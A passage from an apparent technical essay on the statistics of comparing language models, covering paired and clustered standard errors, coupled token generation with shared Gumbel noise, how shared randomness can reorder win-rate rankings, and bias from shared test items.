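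*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also looks mainly at how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and finds that accurate models do so more often. If accurate models also fail more of the same questions, pairing will help most near the top of a leaderboard. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. According to the paper, the two have no known publicly stated relationship.

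### Why one error bar per model can mislead

A leaderboard usually shows one error bar for each model, but the uncertainty of a comparison depends on how often the two models' outcomes differ. Suppose a leaderboard lists two versions from each of two model families, all tested on the same 1,000 questions. Versions from the same family have different outcomes on 4% of the questions, and versions from different families on 30%. A gap of about 1.2 percentage points is statistically significant within a family, but a gap between families has to reach about 3.4 points.

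No set of four error bars can work for comparisons both between versions of a model and between model families. Bars short enough to separate two versions that are 1.2 points apart extend about 0.6 points on each side, so they would also separate models from different families that are only 1.2 points apart. Bars long enough for comparisons between families would hide real differences between versions.

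Readers can also demand too large a gap between two scores by waiting for their error bars to stop overlapping. Wang notes that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models gives HumanEval scores with intervals of about 7 points on either side. Two such intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are about 14 points apart. A test that treats the scores as independent requires a gap of about 10 points, and a paired comparison requires about 7 by Wang's rule of thumb.

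When each model answers each question once, one noise level for the whole test is often accurate enough, because most pairs of models follow the p(1 − p) rule. But *Eval-Arena*, a forerunner of Wang's study, lists thresholds for HumanEval that range from 4.9 to 9.8 points. Averaging several answers per question makes a single noise level less reliable, because the remaining data noise depends on how similar the two models are.

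The safest solution is to publish results for every question, so that readers can calculate the paired error for any two models. Zhou and colleagues did this for their 16 models and could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbors on the leaderboard at the 95% level. The 95% interval for rank covered two to four places for every model but one.

### Related questions

The formulas so far treat questions as independent, but many tests ask several questions about one text or generate many versions of one problem. Miller used results from Anthropic's models to compare ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for related questions. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages.

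In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much scores vary when many test problems share a source. One test used GSM-Symbolic, which generates versions of school mathematics problems from templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten versions from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects but are much less alike than versions of the same template. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

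Clustered errors are unreliable with few groups. When tasks came from two software projects, intervals based on resampling whole projects contained the true score only 53% of the time. Qiu instead estimates the variation between groups from earlier models' results on the same test. Qiu found that three earlier models were nearly as good as ten for planning a typical new evaluation.

Qiu's figures are for single models. In a paired comparison, a template that is equally hard for both models cancels, and the clustered error should use only the differences. If D is the paired difference on a question and D̄ is the average over all n questions, Miller's formula is equivalent to

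$$\text{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups}}\Big(\sum_{\text{questions in group}}(D-\bar D)\Big)^2}.$$

Ignoring clusters of related questions understates the standard error more when each model's answers to a question are averaged. Suppose the paired difference has a prediction variance of 0.18 and a data variance of 0.02, and the gap between the models' pass rates is the same for all ten versions of a problem. With one answer per question, the correct standard error is about 1.4 times the one that ignores clustering. Once averaging removes the prediction noise, it is about 3.2 times as large, because the ten versions share all the remaining noise. Wang doesn't correct for clusters, so the small data-noise figures for SWE-bench are probably too low.

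### Small tests

Standard errors also become less reliable when a test has few questions. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side, assumes that averages are roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, these intervals contained a single model's true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often on smaller tests.

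If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, its estimated standard error is zero, so the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from about 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval, which has almost the same lower limit here.

Paired comparisons have the same problem when two models agree on every question, which can easily happen in the 20-item first stage of the KN example. For paired results, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that estimates both accuracies and their correlation together. Their main simulations give this method some advantage, because the true accuracies are drawn from the distribution it assumes. But it generally did no worse than the usual intervals when they changed that distribution.

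They do not say how many questions are needed for the usual interval to be safe. For paired pass-or-fail results, the number of items on which the two models differ is a better guide than the length of the test. If two models differ on only five of 1,000 safety scenarios, there is very little evidence about which is safer, and an exact test on those five is more reliable than a standard error.

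## Can models also share their sampling randomness?

Two language models can share their sampling randomness if they use the same vocabulary and the evaluator controls how they pick tokens. This technique, called coupled generation, reduces prediction noise, which sharing test items does not reduce. It helps a lot when two versions of one model give short answers, as on a multiple-choice test. The benefit shrinks when answers are long and can disappear when the models are very different.

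### Turning noise into a token

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the answer so far. A sampler draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process repeats until the sampler draws a token that marks the end.

The Gumbel-max method separates the random part of this draw from the rest. The sampler gives each token t its own random number uₜ, uniform between 0 and 1, and converts it into Gumbel noise, Gₜ = −ln(−ln uₜ). If pₜ is the model's probability for token t, the sampler picks the token with the highest value of

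$$\ln p_t + G_t.$$

This gives the right probabilities because −ln uₜ follows an exponential distribution, like the waiting time for a random event. The token with the highest ln pₜ + Gₜ is also the one with the lowest (−ln uₜ)/pₜ, which is a waiting time with rate pₜ. Because the rates sum to 1, token t has the shortest waiting time with probability exactly pₜ.

Once the noise is fixed, the choice of token depends only on the model's probabilities. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every model the same noise for the same token at the same position in the answer. Two copies of a model would then always give identical answers. With separate noise, an evaluator who didn't know they were copies might need many answers to conclude that they were equally good.

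Coupling doesn't change how often each model gives a particular answer, so the expected difference between two models' scores stays the same. Head-to-head win rates can change, though, and so can rankings based on them. Coupling also takes no extra computation. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, samples this way by default, so an evaluator running similar models on the same machine may only need to reuse the seed.

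### A question with two possible answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and A is correct. The first model picks A with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.7. If the noise is 0.37 for A and 0.67 for B, the first model's totals are −0.14 for A and −0.25 for B, so it picks A. The second model's totals are 0.01 and −0.53, so it also picks A. With any shared noise, the second model's total for A is higher than the first's and its total for B is lower, so it picks A whenever the first model does.

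| Outcome | Separate noise | Shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 42% | 60% |
| Only the first model correct | 18% | 0% |
| Only the second model correct | 28% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 12% | 30% |

Sharing the noise reduces the rate of disagreement from 46% to 10%. With separate noise, the variance of the difference is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45. With shared noise, the covariance is 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18, and subtracting it twice leaves a variance of 0.09, so the evaluator needs a fifth as many answers for the same precision.

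Corvelo Benz and colleagues call the property behind this result counterfactual stability. If the noise makes one model pick A, the same noise can make a second model pick B only if the ratio of B's probability to A's is higher in the second model than in the first.

Inversion, the usual way of generating service times in a simulation, lacks this property when there are more than two tokens. It works well for service times because, unlike tokens, they have a natural order. Suppose one model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. Inversion lays these probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, so a shared random number of 0.6 gives B for the first model and C for the second, although each model gives B and C equal probabilities. The two models pick the same token 55% of the time with inversion, 70% with Gumbel-max and 31% with separate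 noise.

No method could exceed 70% agreement in this example. The maximum rate of agreement is one minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) compares Gumbel sampling with the optimal coupling, which reaches the maximum but has to use both models' probabilities together. Gumbel sampling can fall short of the maximum when there are many tokens, but it needs only the shared noise, so an evaluator can run each model separately and add another one later.

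### What the theory guarantees

Proposition 1 of Corvelo Benz and colleagues compares the variance of the score difference under the two designs, both of which give the models the same questions. If A and B are the two models' scores on question x, the result is

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{separate}} = \operatorname{Var}_{\text{shared}} + 2\,E_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}(A,B\mid x)\big],$$

where the covariance comes from shared noise on a fixed question. The proposition as printed uses the overall covariance, which also includes the models' tendency to fail the same hard questions. Sharing the questions has already removed that part in both designs, so it doesn't belong in the formula. The proof of Proposition 2 correctly calculates the covariance one question at a time.

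Proposition 2 covers questions with two possible one-token answers, one of them correct. Both models must have some chance of giving each answer and no chance of giving any other, and the sampler must have counterfactual stability. Under these conditions, sharing the noise always reduces the variance. If the models' chances of being correct are p and q, both are correct with probability min(p, q), which is greater than the pq expected from independent sampling. An evaluator who can see the probabilities doesn't need to sample, because p − q gives the exact difference on each question.

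Proposition 3 covers questions with any number of possible one-token answers, one of which is correct, and assumes that both models give every token a nonzero probability. It states that Gumbel-max reduces the variance if the second model's probabilities are close enough to the first's on every question. How close they must be depends on the first model, and the proposition gives no figure.

How close the models are determines the size of the gain, but sharing randomness can't raise the variance even when they are far apart. Raising the noise on the correct token, or lowering it on any other, never turns a correct answer into a wrong one for either model. Each random input therefore affects both scores in the same direction, so by the earlier result on increasing functions, their covariance is at least zero. This argument fails for answers longer than one token, because the same first token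 can lead one model to a correct answer and the other to a mistake.

### Measured savings

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested six Llama models. Three had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the other three were copies of the largest one, compressed to use less memory. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the models had to answer with a single letter. The researchers repeated each question with ten seeds.

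On college computer science questions, comparing the two smallest models to within about 3.4 percentage points took 40% fewer samples with shared noise than with separate noise. For very similar models, the reduction reached 75%. Both designs used the same questions, so these reductions are in addition to those from ordinary pairing.

Coupling saved almost no samples when the models were very different. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the HumanEval programming problems, some pairs of Llama models had correlations of zero or below and needed as many samples as they did without coupling. In tests of eight Qwen models, coupling saved at least 10% of the samples for about 40% of the pairs on the computer science questions, 61% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval. The eight included compressed and distilled versions of the same models, so coupling would probably save this much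 for a smaller share of pairs on a leaderboard of unrelated models.

### Long answers

A single different token can make two answers diverge permanently, because the models are then continuing different texts and their probabilities may have little in common, even though the noise is the same. If one answer has an extra word, each later word also moves by one position and is matched with different noise. Two simulation runs lose synchronization in the same way when one uses an extra random number.

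If two models have a 99% chance of choosing the same token at each step, their answers will be identical about 37% of the time after 100 tokens, but less than 0.1% of the time after 768. If the chance is 99.9% at each step, their answers will be identical 46% of the time after 768 tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues found that even repeated runs of the same software agent often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and then follow different strategies.

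Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, tested coupling on answers of up to 768 tokens. They compared a small Qwen model with versions of it saved at steps 10, 50 and 250 of further training. Each model answered every prompt 16 times, and a language model scored each answer from 1 to 10. With shared token noise, the standard error was 0.83 to 0.88 times its value with separate noise, so the variance was 23% to 32% lower. These standard errors cover only prediction noise, since the prompts were fixed.

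A second method couples whole answers instead of single tokens, and it reduced the standard error further, to between 0.72 and 0.77 times the original.

1. The original model writes an answer.
2. The evaluator calculates how likely each model is to write exactly that answer.
3. If the updated model is at least as likely to write it as the original, it adopts the answer. Otherwise it adopts the answer with probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods.
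4. If the updated model doesn't adopt the answer, it draws a new one from the answers that it gives more often than the original does, in proportion to the excess.

In the earlier two-answer example, the second model keeps all of the first model's correct answers and three quarters (0.3/0.4) of its wrong ones. It replaces the remaining wrong answers with correct ones, so it is correct 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70% of the time, the same as when it is sampled independently.

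This procedure gives each updated model the highest possible chance of matching the original's whole answer. If the evaluator only wants the difference in scores, matching answers don't need scoring because their scores cancel. In a separate test on lightly updated versions of the same Qwen model, the evaluator could skip 56% of the distinct answers with whole-answer coupling but only 4% with shared token noise. For another small model, SmolLM2, the figures were 91% and 40%.

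The overlap fell quickly as training continued. When Zhang and colleagues compared the original Qwen model only with the version from step 10, they could skip 60% to 80% of the distinct answers. With the version from step 250, they could skip 6% to 7%.

With more than two models, coupling every pair perfectly is generally impossible. *Fast A/B/n Testing* (2026) arranges the candidates in a tree and couples each one with its parent, which preserves every candidate's own distribution. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the tree coupling reduced the standard error to between 0.73 and 0.82 of its original value, about the same reduction as from coupling each version directly with the original model.

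### Sharing noise or averaging answers

Averaging several answers to each question reduces the same noise as coupling but requires more answers. If two models have pass rates of 0.6 and 0.7 on every question, averaging K separate answers from each reduces the variance per question to 0.45/K. Matching the variance of 0.09 from a single coupled pair therefore takes five answers from each model.

The two methods can also be combined. With K seeds and one coupled pair per seed, the variance is 0.09/K. To estimate the error, the analyst should subtract the scores seed by seed and use the variation in those differences. Miller's power formula would overstate the error here because it adds the two models' prediction variances as if their answers were independent.

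Averaging over enough samples can bring prediction noise as close to zero as needed, while a single coupled pair of answers usually leaves some. Suppose the first model has a pass rate of 0.6 on half the questions and 0.7 on the other half, and the second model has the reverse. Their overall scores are equal, but their coupled answers still differ 10% of the time, so the variance of the per-question difference is 0.10. Unlimited averaging would reduce it to 0.01, which comes from real differences between the models on particular questions. Unlike coupling, averaging also makes each model's own score more precise.

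In Zhang and colleagues' test, whole-answer coupling reached a standard error of 0.04 points with 8 answers per prompt, while separate sampling needed 16. They tried only 4, 8 and 16 answers, so the exact saving could be somewhat larger or smaller. Halving the number of answers and skipping the scores that canceled cut the total cost by 46% to 51%. At 16 answers per prompt, generating answers cost more with whole-answer coupling than with separate sampling, but the savings on scoring exceeded the extra cost. When scoring cost a quarter as much, shared token noise became the cheapest option.

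### Why evaluators often can't couple models

Token noise is assigned to the tokens in a vocabulary, so two models can't directly share it if one treats "unsafe" as a single token and the other splits it into "un" and "safe". Small differences are easy to handle. Some Mistral models in Corvelo Benz and colleagues' tests had 768 extra control tokens, and the researchers gave these a probability of zero in the models that lacked them. For larger differences, they suggest converting both models to write one character at a time, but the known conversions are approximate and might change which model does better.

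Coupling also requires access to each model's next-token probabilities or control over its sampler. A company can couple its own models, but an outside evaluator who receives only finished text cannot. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that companies could share the probabilities with a testing platform to make comparisons more efficient. Setting the same seed through two companies' interfaces isn't enough, because the companies may use different samplers and vocabularies.

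Even a single model may give different answers to the same prompt and seed. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server may process a request alongside more or fewer other requests each time, which can change that order. The tiny change in probabilities matters only when two tokens are almost tied, but a long answer has many chances for a near-tie. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) notes that chat interfaces can be nondeterministic even at temperature 0.

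This kind of variation doesn't favor either model, but it weakens the match between their runs. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of how AI agents maintain their memory, fixes everything on the environment's side and runs both versions of an agent on the same machine for each seed. Because the model servers remain nondeterministic, repeating a run recreates the environment but not the score. The study therefore bases its claims only on differences across several seeds.

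Researchers who run an open model themselves and change only one part of it can avoid most of these problems. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) sets no sampling seed in its main experiments. But to test the effect of disabling part of a model's internal activity, it starts the intact and altered versions from the same context and seed, which gives 60 matched pairs for each model and layer. The two versions necessarily share a vocabulary, and they may be similar enough for their answers to stay close.

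Reasoning models are a harder case because they may write thousands of tokens before answering. Corvelo Benz and colleagues turned off the thinking mode of the one Qwen model that had it, so the savings they found on one-letter answers are a poor guide to tests in which models reason at length.

### Sharing an agent's environment

An evaluator who can't control a model's sampling can still fix the environment's seed, so every agent acts in the same world. This works even if the model is available only through a company's servers.

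*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* reports large gains from shared seeds in an economic simulation. A simulated government learns to set taxes for 100 households, with or without a universal basic income. The agents are reinforcement learners, not language models, and each seed fixes the randomness in both their learning and the economy. Across 22 seeds, the results with and without the basic income had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the government's goal and the outcome measured.

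The table shows the estimated effects of the basic income when the government aimed for both high output and low inequality. Both sets of 95% intervals use the same 44 runs, but only one set accounts for the pairing. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Interval with pairing | Interval without pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth Gini | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
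| Income Gini | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| GDP per person (hundred thousands) | −0.94 | −3.14 to 1.26 | −23.05 to 21.17 |
| Taxes as a share of GDP | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

Pairing made the interval for GDP ten times narrower, a reduction that would otherwise have taken about 100 times as many runs. It also made the fall in wealth inequality clearly distinguishable from zero. The correlation was lowest, at 0.68, for wealth inequality when the government's only goal was output. Even in that case, pairing narrowed the interval by about 42%.

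The paper's explanation for the high correlations is that learning settles into one of a few tax regimes. The seed largely determines which regime, and adding a basic income only adjusts it. When the government pursued both goals, the typical gap in GDP between two runs with the same seed was about 6% of the variation across seeds.

We can't expect correlations this high in tests of language-model agents if the seed fixes only the environment. The seed then acts as a shared test item, and the prediction noise from the model's sampling remains. If that sampling accounts for half the variance of each agent's score, two agents tested in the same environments have a correlation of at most 0.5, so pairing can reduce the standard error by at most 29%.

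The remaining noise can be large. On one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. This task was chosen to illustrate the problem, and the paper reports less variation on simpler tasks that use a single application.

Shared environments help most when two agents behave alike. Chattopadhayay and Halder tested GPT-4o on a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The agent hears a sound that points to the correct door 85% of the time, and it can listen again before choosing. Each seed fixed the tiger's position and the errors in the sounds. One version of the agent saw only the latest sound, while another kept written notes on the tiger's likely position. Both opened a door immediately in every game, and both succeeded in 32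 of 40. With separate seeds, their success rates would typically have differed by about 8 percentage points through luck alone. A third version, which received the exact probability of each tiger position, listened 1.45 times on average and succeeded in 38 games.

They planned to run 300 environment seeds with three sampling seeds each, but the cost of the model calls limited them to 40 environment seeds with one sampling seed each. They fixed the model's seed only where the interface allowed it.

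An evaluator with a limited budget has to choose which source of randomness to vary across repeated runs. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) tests Minecraft agents in a single world and repeats each comparison with five agent seeds, matched across conditions. The repeats show how much results vary with the agent's seed but not with the world, so an agent that happens to suit this world may look better than it is. *TANDEM* (2026), a study of cooperating agents that aren't language models, instead tests each method on the same 100 new worlds but trains it only once, so the winning method may just have had a lucky training run.

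As with test questions, new worlds are better than repeated ones if generating them takes no extra resources. Repeating a world is still useful for measuring how much of the variation comes from the agent.

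## Can sharing randomness change which model ranks first?

Sharing randomness cannot change the true order of models ranked by average score, but it can change the order of three or more models ranked by how often each one beats the others. A model's average depends only on its own results, while a win rate, the chance that one model scores higher than another, depends on the joint distribution of their results, the probability of each combination. Sharing randomness changes this joint distribution, so it may change the win rate.

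Win rates are common in tests of open-ended answers, where there is no correct answer to check against. A person or a language model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

### Three models and two prompts

Corvelo Benz and colleagues, who proposed giving models the same token noise, constructed an example in which doing so changes the ranking. Three models answer two prompts, each with two possible answers, one of which the user prefers. The models give the preferred answer to the first prompt with probabilities 0.4, 0.48 and 0.5, and to the second with probabilities 1, 0.9 and 0.89. A model wins a comparison if it gives the preferred answer and its rival does not, and the two tie if both or neither give it.

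Let p and q be the probabilities that a model and its opponent give the preferred answer. With separate noise, the model wins with probability p(1 − q). With shared noise, it wins with probability p − q if p is larger than q and never wins otherwise. With separate noise, Model 3's chances of winning are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.26 on the first prompt, and 0 and 0.89 × 0.1 = 0.089 on the second. Their average is 0.16225. With shared noise, the chances are 0.10, 0.02, 0 and 0, which average 0.03.

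The table also shows what would happen if each model answered its own randomly drawn prompt.

| | Average success | Win rate, separate prompts | Win rate, same prompts, separate noise | Win rate, same prompts, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.700 | 0.215 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
| Model 2 | 0.690 | 0.209 | 0.15675 | 0.0225 |
| Model 3 | 0.695 | 0.212 | 0.16225 | 0.03 |

Model 1 has the highest average success and comes first when the models share nothing. Sharing only the prompts puts model 3 first and model 1 last. Sharing the noise as well ranks the models by average success again. The rankings come from exact probabilities, so collecting more answers would not make them agree.

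With separate noise, a preferred answer wins only when the rival fails. Every rival fails at least half the time on the first prompt, but no more than 11% of the time on the second. Model 1's 0.10 deficit to model 3 on the first prompt therefore affects the win rate much more than its 0.11 lead on the second.

Even with shared noise, ranking by win rate doesn't always match the order of average success. Suppose models A and C both pass each of two prompts 60% of the time, while model B always passes the first and passes the second 10% of the time. B has the lowest average success, at 55%. With separate noise, B's average win rate is 0.22, compared with 0.255 for A and C. With shared noise, A and C always tie with each other, which lowers their win rates to 0.125, and B ranks first with 0.2. With shared noise, a model can therefore drop in the ranking because a closely related model is in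 the same test.

### How to count ties

These reversals happen because a plain win rate treats a tie like a loss. If every answer is either a success or a failure, subtracting losses from wins solves the problem. Model A's success rate is the chance that both models succeed plus the chance that only A does, and B's is the chance that both succeed plus the chance that only B does. The first part cancels, leaving

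$$P(A\text{ wins})-P(B\text{ wins})=p_A-p_B.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on what the models share. If k models all face each other equally often, a model's average of wins minus losses is k/(k − 1) times the difference between its success rate and the average success rate of all k models. In the three-model example, this gives 0.0075 for model 1, 0 for model 3 and −0.0075 for model 2, with either kind of noise.

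Counting a tie as half a win gives the same order. The table shows three ways of scoring the earlier pair of models, which were correct 70% and 60% of the time.

| Treatment of ties | Separate noise | Shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| A tie counts as nothing | 28% to 18% | 10% to 0% |
| Ties are left out | 61% to 39% | 100% to 0% |
| A tie counts as half a win | 55% to 45% | 55% to 45% |

The result looks most different when ties are left out. With shared noise, the better model wins every remaining comparison, although it is correct only 10 percentage points more often.

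Neither remedy is guaranteed to work when answers can have more than two levels of quality. Suppose two models each choose one of three ways to begin an answer, with equal probability. For the three beginnings in order, the first model's answers score 2, 3 and 1, and the second model's score 1, 2 and 3, so both models have the same distribution of scores, with an average of 2. With separate noise, each model wins a third of the comparisons and the rest are ties. With shared noise, both models choose the same beginning, so the first model wins two thirds of the comparisons, loses the rest and ranks first.

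### Six models on 500 chat prompts

Corvelo Benz and colleagues also compared win rates among their six Llama models, using 500 questions from a collection of real chatbot conversations. Each model answered every question with ten seeds, and GPT-4o judged each pair of answers, with ties allowed. The table gives each model's average win rate against the other five.

| Model | Separate noise | Shared noise | Change |
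|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.3863 | 0.3670 | −0.0193 |
| Same model, 8-bit compression | 0.3825 | 0.3562 | −0.0263 |
| Same model, 4-bit compression | 0.3463 | 0.3339 | −0.0124 |
| Same model, another 4-bit method | 0.3310 | 0.3164 | −0.0146 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.2828 | 0.2787 | −0.0041 |
| 1 billion parameters | 0.1664 | 0.1650 | −0.0014 |

The original 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit version were statistically indistinguishable with separate noise, so they tied for first place. With shared noise, the original alone ranked first. The other four models kept their ranks.

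With shared noise, the gap in win rate between the top two models grew from 0.0038 to 0.0108, while the published 95% intervals stayed at about ±0.002. Shared noise therefore separated the models by changing their win rates rather than by making the estimates more precise. The published intervals also look too narrow. Each model has 25,000 matched comparisons (10 seeds × 500 questions × 5 rivals), and even if these were all independent, the interval would be about ±0.006. A gap of 0.0108 would probably still be significant, but neither interval accounts for the uncertainty from choosing a different 500 questions.

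Corvelo Benz and colleagues attribute the lower win rates partly to ties. Sharing the noise increased the 8-bit version's ties with the original model by 24% and its ties with the two 4-bit versions by 11% and 15%. They also prove that Gumbel-max sampling produces more ties between one-token answers when the models are similar enough. The table fits this explanation, since win rates fell most for the four versions of the largest model, each of which had three similar models in the test, and fell very little for the two smaller models. The average win rates don't show whether the original model's lead in wins minus losses also grew.

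The experiment used one set of prompts and one judge, whose preferences may differ from people's. It also didn't cover Elo or Bradley–Terry ratings, which convert head-to-head results into a strength score for each model.

### The system most likely to give the best result

Simulation researchers face a similar choice of criterion. Goldsman and colleagues describe a company that has simulated 25 inventory policies for a warehouse and could choose either the one with the highest expected profit or the one most likely to have the highest actual profit. Statisticians call the second problem multinomial selection, because the counts of how often each policy comes first follow a multinomial distribution.

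The system that wins most often can differ from the one with the highest average, even when the systems share no randomness. *Selecting the Best System* (Chick, 1997) gives an example in which one system always scores 10, while the other scores 9 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1. The first system wins 90% of the time, but the second has the higher average, 10.1. *Estimating the probability that a simulated system will be the best* (Miller, Nelson and Reilly, 2002) argues that the chance of coming first is sometimes more relevant than long-run performance.

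The classic procedure, which Bechhofer, Elmaghraby and Morse published in 1959, is simple.

1. The experimenter chooses the desired probability of correct selection and the smallest ratio worth detecting between the two highest chances of winning. A table then gives the number of rounds.
2. In each round, every candidate runs once and the one with the best result wins.
3. The procedure selects the candidate with the most wins.

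*The Multinomial Selection Problem* (Övütmen, 2007) lists 29 rounds for a 90% chance of picking the best of three candidates if the best is twice as likely to win a round as the runner-up, and 427 rounds if it is only 1.2 times as likely.

Shared random numbers change the chances of winning themselves. If two candidates have normally distributed scores with means μ₁ and μ₂, the same variance σ² and correlation ρ, the first wins a round with probability

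$$P(X_1>X_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. A higher correlation makes the denominator smaller, so the candidate with the higher mean wins more often.

Övütmen simulated this for means of 1 and 0 and a variance of 1, using a version of the procedure that stops once one candidate is far enough ahead. The table also shows the chance of winning calculated from the formula.

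| Correlation | Better candidate's chance of winning a round | Correct selections | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 98.12% | 7.20 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 99.80% | 5.82 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 100.00% | 4.11 |

The procedure was right more often after fewer rounds, as with ordinary variance reduction, but sharing randomness also raised the true chance of winning from 76% to 99%. This change does no harm if the experimenter only wants to know which of these two candidates is better, because the one with the higher mean is the favorite at every correlation below 1. But it would be misleading to report 99% as the chance of winning when the two systems run independently.

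With three models, sharing randomness can change which one is most likely to rank first. Suppose two versions of one model have scores with mean 0.2 and an unrelated model has scores with mean 0, all with a standard deviation of 1. If all the scores are independent, each version ranks first about 36% of the time and the unrelated model 28%. If sharing instead makes the two versions' scores almost identical but leaves them uncorrelated with the unrelated model's, the versions split their wins and each ranks first about 28% of the time. The unrelated model then ranks first 44% of the time, although it has the lowest mean and would usually lose to either version in a two-way contest.

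The effect of sharing also depends on how the procedure uses the results. Miller, Nelson and Reilly (1998), in *Efficient multinomial selection in simulation*, introduced a method that compares every combination of the candidates' results, including results from different rounds. Three candidates with 29 rounds each give 24,389 combinations, but only 29 of these take all three results from the same round. If the candidates share random numbers within each round, the classic procedure estimates each candidate's chance of winning with sharing, while this method mostly estimates the chance without it. Miller and Bauer showed how shared random numbers affect the probability of correct selection under both procedures in a simple case with two systems.

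Goldsman and colleagues define the chance of winning for candidates whose results are independent. By that definition, the classic procedure generally estimates the wrong quantity when candidates share random numbers.

### Which win rate is the right one?

The argument for shared noise is that it removes luck from each comparison. If the prompt and the noise are the same, any difference between two answers must come from the models. Two copies of one model always tie when they share noise, but with separate noise one often beats the other by chance. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that a model's advantage in ordinary head-to-head tests may therefore not be genuine.

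But luck in individual comparisons averages out over many repetitions, so two identical copies would win about equally often. With separate noise, model 3 would still rank first however many times the comparisons were repeated, because the win rate rewards success on prompts where rivals often fail.

Separate noise also matches what users see. Someone who sends the same question to two chatbots gets two independently sampled answers, so the win rate with separate noise predicts how often that person will prefer one chatbot's answer. The warehouse is different because the company will face only one sequence of customer orders, whichever policy it chooses. To find out which policy would earn the most from those orders, the company should simulate all the policies with the same demand.

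A win rate with shared noise also depends on how the sampler turns noise into tokens. In the earlier example, the first model gave tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the second gave them 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. If only B is correct, the second model wins 15% of comparisons and the first wins none with Gumbel-max, while with inversion the second wins 30% and the first wins 15%. Both samplers reproduce each model's probabilities exactly, so the models alone don't determine which result is right. Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual stability, the property that gives the Gumbel-max result, may not suit every application, and they leave open how much the choice of sampler matters.

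Most people don't compare two answers every time they ask a question, so an average score may be more useful than either win rate. Chick argues more generally that if the score measures how much the decision-maker values each result, the standard axioms of decision theory favor the option with the highest expected score. An evaluator with such scores can share the noise and rank the models by their averages, which gains precision without changing the quantity being estimated. If only head-to-head judgments are available, separate noise is the better default for predicting users' preferences, and shared noise is more useful to a developer who wants to know what an update changed.

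## When do shared test items bias the ranking?

Shared test items bias a ranking when something about the test helps or hurts one model more than another. Let μ_A be model A's true score on the tasks the evaluator cares about. Let b_A be its systematic error, the amount by which the test would still misstate that score after unlimited items and repetitions. The observed difference between models A and B is then

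$$\bar A-\bar B=(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(b_A-b_B)+\text{noise}.$$

Giving both models the same items reduces the noise in the comparison. The models' systematic errors cancel only if they are equal, and any difference between those errors stays the same size however many items the models share.

Pairing can therefore make a wrong conclusion more likely. Suppose two models are equally safe, but the test's wording makes model B fail 1.5 percentage points more often. In the earlier example of a thousand scenarios, the standard error was 0.875 points with separate scenarios and 0.63 with shared ones. A typical interval would then run from −0.2 to 3.2 points with separate scenarios, which includes the true difference of zero, and from 0.3 to 2.7 with shared ones, which excludes it. The evaluator would wrongly find a significant difference 40% of the time with separate scenarios, 66% with shared ones, and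 almost every time with 10,000 shared scenarios.

### When the mix of items favors one model

Model A's chance of passing item x has three parts:

$$s_A(x)=\mu_A+d(x)+g_A(x).$$

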